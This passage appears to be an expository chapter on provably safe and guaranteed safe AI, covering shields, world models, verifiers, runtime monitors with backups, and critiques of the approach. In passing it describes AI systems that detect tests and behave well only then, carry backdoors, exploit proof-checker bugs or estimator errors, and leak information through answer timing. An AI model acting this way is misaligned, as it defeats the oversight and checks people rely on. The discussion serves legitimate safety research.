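A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method works even with a network that somebody else has already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action by the system could rule out.

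In one of their experiments, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block without hitting the walls. Building the shield took 2 seconds. With the shield, the car never crashed, even at the start of training, and it learned faster than it did without the shield, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In another experiment, a network played Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield ensured that the submarine always surfaced in time, and the network scored about as well as it did without the shield.

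Later researchers have built shields for surroundings that behave randomly or whose workings are unknown, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) cites several. But the method has limits whichever network is used. Alshiekh and colleagues say its main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when, though they don't see how anyone could do without one. And as with the blocked drain, the guarantee ends if the surroundings do something the model rules out, since the game then counts as won under its rules, whatever happens next.

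The number of possible actions is also a problem. A computer can work out in advance when each of a valve's two settings is safe, but an AI agent that writes programs or sends messages has far too many possible actions for that. A checker would have to verify a separate proof for each output as it comes, as the kernel did with Necula and Lee's packet filters.

A shield also needs the state of the world as input. In Seaquest, the network received only the screen image, but the shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real car has no simulator to supply this information. If its shield relies on another neural network to locate the walls, that network is part of the trusted base, and nobody can write its specification.

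## The 2024 proposal: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier

A shield works for a tank or a simulated car because someone can list the possible actions and model the surroundings. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed putting proof checks on everything a dangerous AI might use, including data centres, drones and machines that make DNA. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They argued that no AGI, however intelligent, could prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

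Under their plan, AI systems would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, as neural networks do now. They would then rewrite these as proof-carrying code, the kind of program Necula and Lee had designed for packet filters. An industry standard would require powerful hardware to reject any code without a proof. People would write the specifications and the proof checker, and AI would produce the code and the proofs.

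One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the DNA machine and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the terrorists would have to get past all three. Tegmark and Omohundro thought proofs could be useful before anyone had defined harm mathematically. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is much easier to specify, and proving it would make AI harder to steal or misuse.

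They argued that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and that ordinary code doing the same job could run just as efficiently. They conceded that an AI might already have to be an AGI before it could write everything it has learned as code, which might be too late. They proposed instead that another AI examine the trained network and extract its algorithms.

### Is proof the only way?

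The paper's subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved, some situation fits the axioms but violates the property. They conclude that a powerful enough AGI may find the violation, and that a malicious one would exploit it.

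We can try this on the tank. If the drain may remove anything from 0 to 5 units a minute, the 5-minute plan has no proof, and there is a violation: 60, 68, 76, 84, 92, 100. But this violation is in the model. If the real drain never blocks, the tank won't overflow, even without a proof. The argument is stronger when an opponent can block the drain on purpose, which is the case Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind.

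A proof can also exist without anyone being able to write it down, as with a list of every state a computer can reach. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every system without a *known* proof has a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure might turn out to be safe without proofs. They object that nobody could be sure of this in advance, and that an AGI could manufacture other kinds of evidence. (An AGI might also exploit a bug in the proof checker, as people and AI systems did with Lean's in 2026.)

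### The case against relying on tests

In 2024 Dalrymple and sixteen other researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Wing, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a more general framework. They accept guarantees about probabilities as well as absolute ones, and don't require special hardware. In their position paper, they argue for a line of research and don't report a working system. Much of their argument is that testing alone can't make a very capable AI safe enough.

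"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate later fell below 0.4% a decade, which the paper credits to better theory. The precedent is loose, since materials and inspection presumably improved too. The paper also gives more specific reasons why testers can miss problems. Someone might have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. An AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Over long periods, conditions also drift away from those of the tests, partly because powerful AI changes them.

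We can draw stronger conclusions from tests when we know how a system's parts combine. Suppose a car's camera and its laser scanner each miss an obstacle at most once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, both miss it at most once in a million times. But if fog blinds both at once, they could both miss it as often as once in 1,000 times.

Any such estimate still assumes that real use resembles the tests. Proofs also need assumptions, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model puts them in writing, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also expect proofs to take less work with practice, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods, whereas each new AI system needs its own round of tests. They still want testing to continue alongside proofs.

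### The formal definition

Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions available to the AI system, and O the observations it can make. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) for the set of all subsets of X. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The definition has four parts:

- a policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
- a world model m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))
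- a safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
- a verifier V : Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1])

The *policy* takes the whole history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The 5-minute plan for the tank is a policy that ignores its observations. It pumps 8 units a minute for five minutes and then stops, whatever the gauge reads.

The *world model* takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because we can assign probabilities to some uncertainties but not to others. Suppose we know that the drain has a 1% chance of being blocked in any given minute. When it works, it removes between 2 and 5 units, but we don't know how likely each amount is. For each amount d in that range, the set then includes one distribution, in which the drain removes nothing with probability 0.01 and d with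 probability 0.99.

The *specification* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of policy π and world model m. For the tank, this number, ψ(π, m), could be the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that the level never exceeds 95. The *verifier* returns a set of numbers, such as an interval, as its answer for ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if this set lies within a permissible range, such as 0.999 to 1.

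Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The formal definition only requires the verifier to "estimate" ψ, so even a bad estimator would technically qualify. Anyone using the definition has to require soundness separately.

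### The tank with a drain that blocks

Suppose the policy reads the gauge at the start of every minute, pumps 8 units if the level is at most 85, and otherwise pumps nothing. The drain can remove anything from 0 to 5 units a minute, with no probabilities assigned to the amounts. The invariant is that the level is at most 95.

The invariant holds at the start, when the level is 60. If the level is at most 85, it can rise to at most 85 + 8 = 93 in the next minute. If it is above 85 but no more than 95, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. The invariant therefore holds after every minute, so the tank never overflows, however long the system runs and however often the drain blocks. In this model ψ(π, m) = 1. The maximum of 93 leaves 2 units to spare, so the proof would still hold if the gauge read up to 2 units too low.

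Researchers have verified many tanks like this. *Parametric Systems* (2019) uses an invariant to check that a controller with an alarm level keeps water below an overflow level. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) verifies what it calls the "classic water tank example", using differential equations for the flow between readings.

The 5-minute plan does need probabilities, because it doesn't look at the gauge. Suppose the drain is blocked for k of the five minutes. In the others it removes at least 2 units each, so the final level is at most

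60 + 5 × 8 − 2 × (5 − k) = 90 + 2k.

This exceeds 95 only if k is at least 3. How likely that is depends on how blockages behave.

| | Each minute is independent | A blocked drain stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| When the plan can overflow | The drain is blocked in at least 3 of the 5 minutes | The drain blocks in one of the first 3 minutes |
| Calculation | 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ | 1 − 0.99³ |
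| Probability of overflow, at most | about 0.00001 | about 0.03 |

Both models give a working drain a 1% chance of blocking each minute, but their answers differ by a factor of about 3,000. If the permissible range for ψ is 0.999 to 1, the plan passes under the model that treats the minutes as independent and fails under the one in which blockages last. Leaves seldom clear from a drain within a minute, so an engineer who assumed independence to simplify the calculation would approve a plan that was far too risky.

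These figures are upper limits because they assume that a working drain removes only 2 units. If a working drain always removed 5, the tank would overflow only if the drain was blocked for all five minutes. If blockages are independent from minute to minute, the probability of that is one in ten billion.

### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. These levels matter most:

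| Part | Level | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| | 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| | 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| | 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 2 | Ordinary language that an AI interprets |
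| | 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| | 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise human concepts |
| | 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1 | Informal testing |
| | 6 | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| | 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has left unchecked |
| | 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
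| | 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The specification for the tank is at Level 3, and the proof of the 85 rule is at Level 10. The world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers build by hand at Level 4 or 5, but Level 3 seems a better fit for this one because someone took the drain's limits from experience. The zlib theorem, which needs no world model, is at Level 5.

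A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, even a short, readable proof establishes only what happens in the simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, but their definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, like those at Level 6. A search that would eventually cover everything gives no figure for the risk today. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can rely on the checker instead of reading the proof.

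A specification also differs from the rewards that many AI systems learn to maximise because it must have a highest possible value, so a system can satisfy it completely and gains nothing by going further. For example, once the tank is certain to stay at or below 95, extra caution cannot improve the score.

### Sound abstraction

A *sound abstraction* is an overapproximation that replaces a system's detailed states with simpler ones. Every step the system can take must have a matching step in the simpler model, as in the seL4 proof.

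The tank example needs an abstraction, because water doesn't come in whole units. The abstract level is the real level rounded up, so a real level of 63.4 becomes 64. If the pump adds 8 units and the drain removes 2.7, the real level becomes 68.7, which rounds up to 69. The abstract model must allow a step from 64 to 69, and it does, because its drain can remove 3 units.

In general, if the real level rounds up to n and the pump is on, the next level rounds up to a whole number from n + 3 to n + 6. The abstract model reaches exactly these levels when the drain removes 5, 4, 3 or 2 units, so a proof for whole numbers also covers fractions. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have been a mistake because a real level of 95.4 would have counted as 95.

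Starting from the laws of physics would be much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be "immense", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such abstractions as "challenging to construct". Physics also wouldn't be enough, because its laws don't determine whether there are leaves in the drain. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a molecule's toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

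### What the framework takes from program verification

Every part of the 2024 framework has a counterpart in older work on programs.

| Program verification | Guaranteed safe AI | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Policy | Pump 8 if the level is at most 85, otherwise 0 |
| Precondition, or assumption about the environment | World model | The level starts at 60, and the drain removes 0 to 5 units a minute |
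| Postcondition, or property that must always hold | Safety specification | The level never exceeds 95 |
| Proof certificate | Proof certificate | The invariant, with the argument that each minute preserves it |
| Proof checker | Verifier | Whoever checks the two cases |

In one of the paper's examples, formally verifying an AI's output is just program verification. An AI system translates a program from C to Rust, and the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of the program's preconditions and a description of what an attacker can do.

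The three-part structure also resembles the three inputs that Seshia and colleagues listed in 2016. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the structure back to a 1961 paper by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon on GPS, an early problem-solving program.

### What is new

The most obvious addition is probability. Hoare's rules either prove that a postcondition holds or prove nothing, whereas ψ can be a probability such as 0.97. Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for ways to prove that the probability of a bad outcome is below a given limit. Researchers had analysed random systems before, but the new framework includes probability in its basic definition.

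The world models may also be learned. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can build a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but perhaps not for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest having language models write the world model as a readable probabilistic program that experts could audit. Or a system could learn many candidate models from data and weight them by how well they fit. Doing this exactly usually takes far too much computation, so the system would have to approximate.

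A learned model is more useful for proofs if we know how wrong it can be. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn models people can analyse formally, and cites work in which the error from simplifying the world is measurable. Suppose a system learns that the tank's drain removes 2 to 5 units a minute, and we know each figure is off by at most half a unit. We can widen the range to 1.5 to 5.5 and redo the proof. Under the 5-minute plan, the tank's level then reaches at most 60 + 5 × (8 − 1.5) = 92.5, which is still safe.

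It is hard to know how large the error is. Wing proposed adding a description of the data, D, to the statement, making it D, M ⊨ P. D covers the data a learned system will meet, including data nobody has seen yet. But D might rest on the same assumptions people used to build the system, so a mistake could affect both. Wing suggested checking D with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand.

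People are part of the surroundings too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a model that predicted them accurately would itself be an AGI, and it might be impossible to understand. They therefore recommend modelling people like the drain, by specifying a range of possible behaviour without assigning probabilities. They call this *nondeterminism*.

For example, suppose an operator can add up to 2 units of water a minute by hand, and the drain always removes at least 2. When the pump is on, the level rises to at most 85 + 8 + 2 − 2 = 93. When the pump is off, the level can't rise, because the drain removes at least as much as the operator adds. The 85 rule is therefore safe whatever the operator does within that limit.

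But if the drain can also block, the operator could make the tank overflow even with the pump off. No rule for the pump can be safe in that model, because the policy doesn't control the operator's tap. Engineers would have to change the system, perhaps by adding a valve that shuts off the tap, or find a good reason to exclude that behaviour from the model. Much of the dispute over the framework is about whether they can do this for people in general.

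The framework's safety specification is also about outcomes in the world instead of the AI's outputs. Most program proofs don't do this, but control engineers had long proved properties of physical systems such as aircraft and tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the practice to much less predictable settings, including household robotics, medical diagnosis and climate stabilisation.

An alternative is to make the AI's policy understandable and verify it directly, without a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world may be simpler than a good policy for acting in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Chess favours their argument because its rules describe everything that can happen on the board. They accept that the policy may be simpler in some fields, and that only experience will settle the question.

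### When nobody can find a proof

If nobody can prove that a failure is impossible, the next best result is a proven upper limit on its probability, like the 0.03 for the 5-minute plan. Calculating that figure requires a known model. When several models are plausible, the method has to account for uncertainty about which one is right.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate harm when one of the candidate models of the world is correct but nobody knows which. Averaging all the models' estimates can give the correct one too little weight. Always using the highest estimate is safe, but lets a single absurd model block every action. The paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the models that are still plausible given the data.

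Suppose the committee initially assigns probability 0.5 to each of two theories about the drain. Under one, blockages in different minutes are independent, and under the other, a blocked drain stays blocked. The average probability of overflow is then about 0.015. If the operators accept a risk of up to 0.02, the 5-minute plan passes under averaging but fails under the cautious method, which uses 0.03.

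A record without blockages, however long, can't show which theory is right, because both theories give the same probability to each minute without a blockage. One blockage that clears by itself would rule out the theory that blockages last. The cautious method would then use 0.00001 and accept the plan.

The theorem behind this concerns a list that ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it. If α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list forever, so the highest estimate of harm on the list is never below the true one. In the drain example, δ = 0.02 would require α to be below 0.01.

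The theorem holds only if the true theory is on the list at the start. If water sometimes flows backwards through the drain, both theories are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. A simpler version, for independent observations from an unchanging source, guarantees only that the estimate will be high enough after some unspecified number of observations, so nobody can tell when the protection begins.

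Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with ten slot machines, where a payout above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the method blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list several problems to solve before such a guardrail could be used on a real AI. One is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the AI might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

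### Short horizons and a backup

Safety is easier to prove over short periods. If the drain might stay blocked, the 5-minute plan has up to a 3% chance of causing an overflow, but the 4-minute plan can't cause one. Someone can then read the gauge and use the verifier to check a new plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying AI systems for limited periods in this way, and shutting them down or switching them to a safe mode if the next verification fails.

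A proof that covers only a short period can miss a danger that comes just after it. The earlier car needs 22.5 metres to brake from 15 metres a second. If it is travelling at that speed 20 metres from a wall, it won't hit the wall in the next second even if nobody brakes, so a proof covering only that second would succeed even though a crash is already unavoidable. Each proof must therefore also show that a safe course of action will still be available when the period ends.

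Control engineers handle this with the *Simplex architecture*, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. An unverified controller runs the system as long as a monitor detects no imminent violation. If the monitor detects one, a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified backup. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

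*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks made while the system runs can replace verifying the backup controller in advance, so both the main and backup controllers can be neural networks. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

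For the tank, the backup is to switch off the pump. Suppose a monitor checks the gauge every minute during the 5-minute plan and switches off the pump if the level after t minutes is above 60 + 6t, the most an unblocked drain would allow. If the level passes every check through the fourth minute, it is at most 84 at that point and can reach at most 92 in the fifth, even with the drain blocked. If the monitor switches off the pump earlier, the level peaks lower. The chance of an overflow therefore falls from as much as 3% to zero, provided that the gauge is accurate and the pump switches off when signalled.

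Switching off an AI system is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup also has to be trustworthy in the conditions that made the main model fail.

### How errors in the model add up

Some people object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Part of the reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and someone has proved that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps in the model. The policy then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

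(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. If each step takes a minute, as it does for the tank, 1,000 steps take about 17 hours.

| Chance of error per step, ε | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for a year (525,600 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.59 |
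| 0.000000001 | 0.999999 | 0.9995 |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time supports a guarantee of only a 37% chance of staying safe over a period of less than a day. The real chance may be much higher, since many of the model's errors do no harm.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been none so far*. If we know only that each step, considered separately, has at most a probability ε of error, the guarantee for n steps falls to 1 − nε, which is zero when n is 1,000 and ε is 0.001.

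The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof. To be 95% confident that the tank's model is wrong in fewer than one minute in a million, an engineer would have to test it for about three million minutes, or nearly six years, without finding an error. Even then, the engineer would have to assume that the drain will keep behaving as it did during the test.

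## Whether safety and the world can be written down precisely enough

An engineer can describe the tank in a few lines. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody will soon be able to do the same for the AI threats that worry people most, such as engineered viruses and mass disinformation. The essay lists five limitations:

1. Proofs are about symbols, so at best they will cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.
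2. Most of the serious threats are too complex to model.
3. Nobody can measure the starting conditions that a precise model would need.
4. AI won't help enough with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one it describes.

Omohundro answered in the comments, and Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied at length.

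### A Mars lander and the laws of physics

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out design errors in the computer system that helped it land. Dickson points out that the engineers proved nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined. This is the objection Fetzer made in 1988.

About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to programming errors. If verification had removed all of those errors, the failure rate would have dropped from 50% to 40%. The failure rate includes missions since the 1960s, so it probably overstates the danger to a modern lander.

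Dickson also claims that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. One commenter offered as a counterexample a verification, published in 2015, of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. That proof does concern how aircraft move, but it covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. It is therefore a proof about an approximation, which the first limitation allows.

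According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology all lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro disagreed about physics, citing an argument by the physicist Sean Carroll that the known laws cover everything in ordinary experience. These laws hold at energies up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts. Engineers also have simpler models of things such as fluids and elastic materials, which they have tested against experiments.

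Knowing the laws of physics doesn't mean we can calculate with them. Another participant argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure.

To objections like this, Omohundro answered that a proof need not calculate what will happen. Take a weight on a spring, which obeys ma = −kx, where m is its mass, a its acceleration, x its distance from rest and k the stiffness of the spring. If v is its speed, its energy is

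E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is always 0, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative, the weight can never get further than √(2E/k) from its rest position, however long it bounces. The constant energy is an invariant, like the ones we used for loops.

A critic replied that brains and neural networks are unlikely to have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still constrain them and prove they stay within the constraints.

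### How much detail?

In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro asked whether an attacker, perhaps an AI, could cause such a blackout on purpose, and how valuable it would be to have designs that provably prevent it.

Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. The calculation is impossible from basic physics but trivial from a circuit diagram, which assumes that power sources never fail. A model with an intermediate level of detail requires a list of the ways a generator can fail, and the proof covers only the failures on that list.

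Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and proposed to bound the probability of failures and limit the damage. One suggestion was an anchor that drops by itself when the ship's systems stop working. This makes the modelling much easier, because the model can allow for a power failure at any moment and for any reason, and the proof then depends only on the ship's weight, its top speed and a lower limit on the anchor's grip. The engineers would still have to justify that lower limit, but they can measure how well an anchor holds.

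### Simulating a body, or putting bounds on it

Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. The most advanced cell simulation the essay cites, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one "minimal" cell. Such a cell is much simpler than a human one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

The simulation would also need the state of the body at the start. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes. One of the scientists, Viren Jain, thought a map of an entire human brain was unlikely in the next few decades.

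Modelling has improved since then, but not nearly enough for what Dickson describes. The group behind the 2022 simulation has since simulated a minimal cell's whole cycle of growth and division, which takes about 100 minutes. Other researchers have published a map of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has around 600,000 times as many.

Ammann replies that a safety proof needs an overapproximation, which doesn't have to be precise. "The temperature will stay below 50" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. The proof about the tank needed a lower limit on what the drain removes, not the position of every leaf. It didn't need an exact starting level either. If we know only that the tank holds between 55 and 60 units, we do the calculation for 60.

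This answers the point about starting conditions if someone can find bounds that are true and narrow enough to be useful. One of Ammann's examples shows how hard that is. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the model is useful but not known to be sound. For such cases, Ammann recommends a monitor and a backup controller.

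People are even harder to model. One reader asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate its users. Ammann had suggested limiting what an AI can communicate by accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the *only* correct one. The AI can then give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Another reader built on this by proposing to model people as safe from any message shorter than N bits.

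With 20 such answers, an AI could choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences, and every one would have to be harmless. The reader who proposed the limit admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI might send extra information through the timing of its answers. The limit would also exclude most of what people use chatbots for.

Ammann doesn't propose using the framework for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. It suits problems with well-understood science, such as running an electrical grid or a supply chain. So the two sides hardly disagree about disinformation, one of Dickson's main examples.

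In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful near-future AI when arguing that it is necessary. He said the approach was "vaporware" until someone demonstrated it. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old.

Ammann supports the narrower uses, arguing that secure power grids, water supplies and software would limit the damage a hostile AI or its users could do. That is a good reason to verify these systems, but doing so would not guarantee that the chatbot itself is safe.

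### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model and a safety specification don't solve the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions and that a world model at least puts them in writing. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

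Every method needs assumptions, but some are harder to justify than others. When we test a plan on the real tank, the test includes the real drain, so we don't have to describe it. We only have to assume that it will keep behaving as it did in the test. A proof requires us to describe the drain, but it also covers days unlike any we have tested.

Writing the assumptions down helps people challenge them, but only the ones somebody thought to include. An engineer who has never heard of the second pipe into the tank won't write "the second pipe is closed". The line "nothing else flows in" covers the pipe, but a reader could easily agree to it without checking for other pipes.

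Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, they say, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough for safety.

An AI's being able to find a plan that would cause harm doesn't show that a verifier could prove its outputs safe. The AI needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes as it sees what happens, while the verifier has to recognise every harmful plan in advance.

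Even so, replacing a question about an output with one about the world model can be worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. Asking whether a plan will overflow a tank becomes asking whether the drain always removes at least 2 units a minute, which someone can measure. But to prove that a molecule won't hurt anyone, we would need to know whether a model of the human body is accurate, and that is at least as hard as the original question.

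### The bug in someone else's database

A program's surroundings should be the easiest to model, because they consist of other programs. But a commenter on Dickson's essay, who likes the idea of proof-carrying code, explained why modeling can fail even here.

One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But suppose the program queries a database server over the internet, and the server runs an old version of MySQL with an undiscovered bug that some sequence of ordinary queries triggers. It is hard to see how anyone could specify that the program never sends that sequence, because nobody knows which sequence it is.

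We could model the server in three ways, none of which works well:

- **By its manual.** The bug is a departure from the manual, so it isn't in the model. The verifier would accept a program that triggers it.
- **By its actual code.** The bug is now in the model, but the verifier needs the code of every version of every server that the program might reach.
- **By an overapproximation that allows any response.** Every query might then do harm, so the verifier rejects every program that sends one.

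It makes more sense to verify the server. If someone proves that it handles every possible sequence of queries correctly, it doesn't matter which queries a hostile program sends. The seL4 proof covers malicious programs in the same way. Omohundro mainly wants this kind of protection for infrastructure.

Claret (2025), in *Formal verification for SQLite*, suggested formally verifying this widely used database now that verification is getting easier. The proof would not cover the compiler or the operating system, and people would also have to replace the old servers.

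The commenter thought that proving a piece of DNA harmless was the same kind of problem, because the danger also lies in how something else will respond. But they thought it was much harder, because nobody can replace the human immune system with a verified one.

### Four rules for a DNA machine

Machines that make DNA to order already exist, and a dangerous order could cause a pandemic. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagined design software that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since people don't even know what all human DNA does.

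Omohundro replied that they had assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and wanted proof that the machine would make only those. He said they had never proposed a system for working out which sequences are safe. Another defender complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than anyone had made.

That complaint is only partly fair. The 2023 paper does use the phrase "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which an AI must verify that a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. But the 2023 paper also lists machines that can't make *certain* pathogens among the easier, more immediate goals. The critics are right about the broad claim of safety for humans, but most of their arguments don't apply to the narrower claim about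 specific pathogens.

A narrow rule might require the machine to refuse any order containing a stretch of 50 letters that matches a stretch from a list of forbidden sequences in at least 45 places. Each listed stretch rules out about 534 million 50-letter sequences, but the software only has to count matches. We could prove that it applies the rule correctly to every possible order without knowing any biology. To prove something about the DNA the machine produces, we would also need a model of the machine, including how often it inserts a wrong letter and whether anyone can bypass the software.

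Ammann proposes a rule in between. To guarantee that a virus won't infect anyone, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the pair could let the virus in. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, there are 90,000 pairs to check, each in a tiny patch of membrane. This is much less work than simulating 36 trillion cells. But the rule would reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

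But checking pairs might not be sound, because HIV normally needs two proteins on the cell to get in, and neither would be enough by itself. A safer rule would reject anything that binds to a surface protein, but it would also reject many more harmless sequences. Ammann acknowledges that the whole scheme, which also includes stockpiling antibody designs, is too hard for current technology.

| Rule for the machine | What the world model must describe | What a proof would leave open |
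|---|---|---|
| Never make anything harmful to humans | The machine, the human body, and what people will do with the product | Cases where people disagree about what counts as harm |
| Never make a virus that can enter human cells | The machine, and how viral proteins interact with cells | Toxins and other dangers that aren't viruses |
| Never make a listed sequence or one close to it | The machine | Every danger that isn't on the list |
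| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine | Mistakes by whoever approves them |

The third rule is the least burdensome, but it fails in the scenario that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, where terrorists use AI to design a *new* virus, because a list of known pathogens wouldn't include it. The fourth rule would stop them, because the machine would refuse any new design until the board approved it. But the board would then have to judge whether each new sequence is harmful, which is the question nobody could formalise, and honest researchers would have to wait for its decisions. None of these rules affects a machine that doesn't have the check.

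Dickson and Martinez Suñe also disagreed about how strong the guarantee has to be. Dickson wrote that advocates mostly promise a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe called this inaccurate, because the 2024 framework also accepts proven limits on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that a guarantee allowing a 1% chance of making a bioweapon is of little interest. If each order carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 orders would be about 63%.

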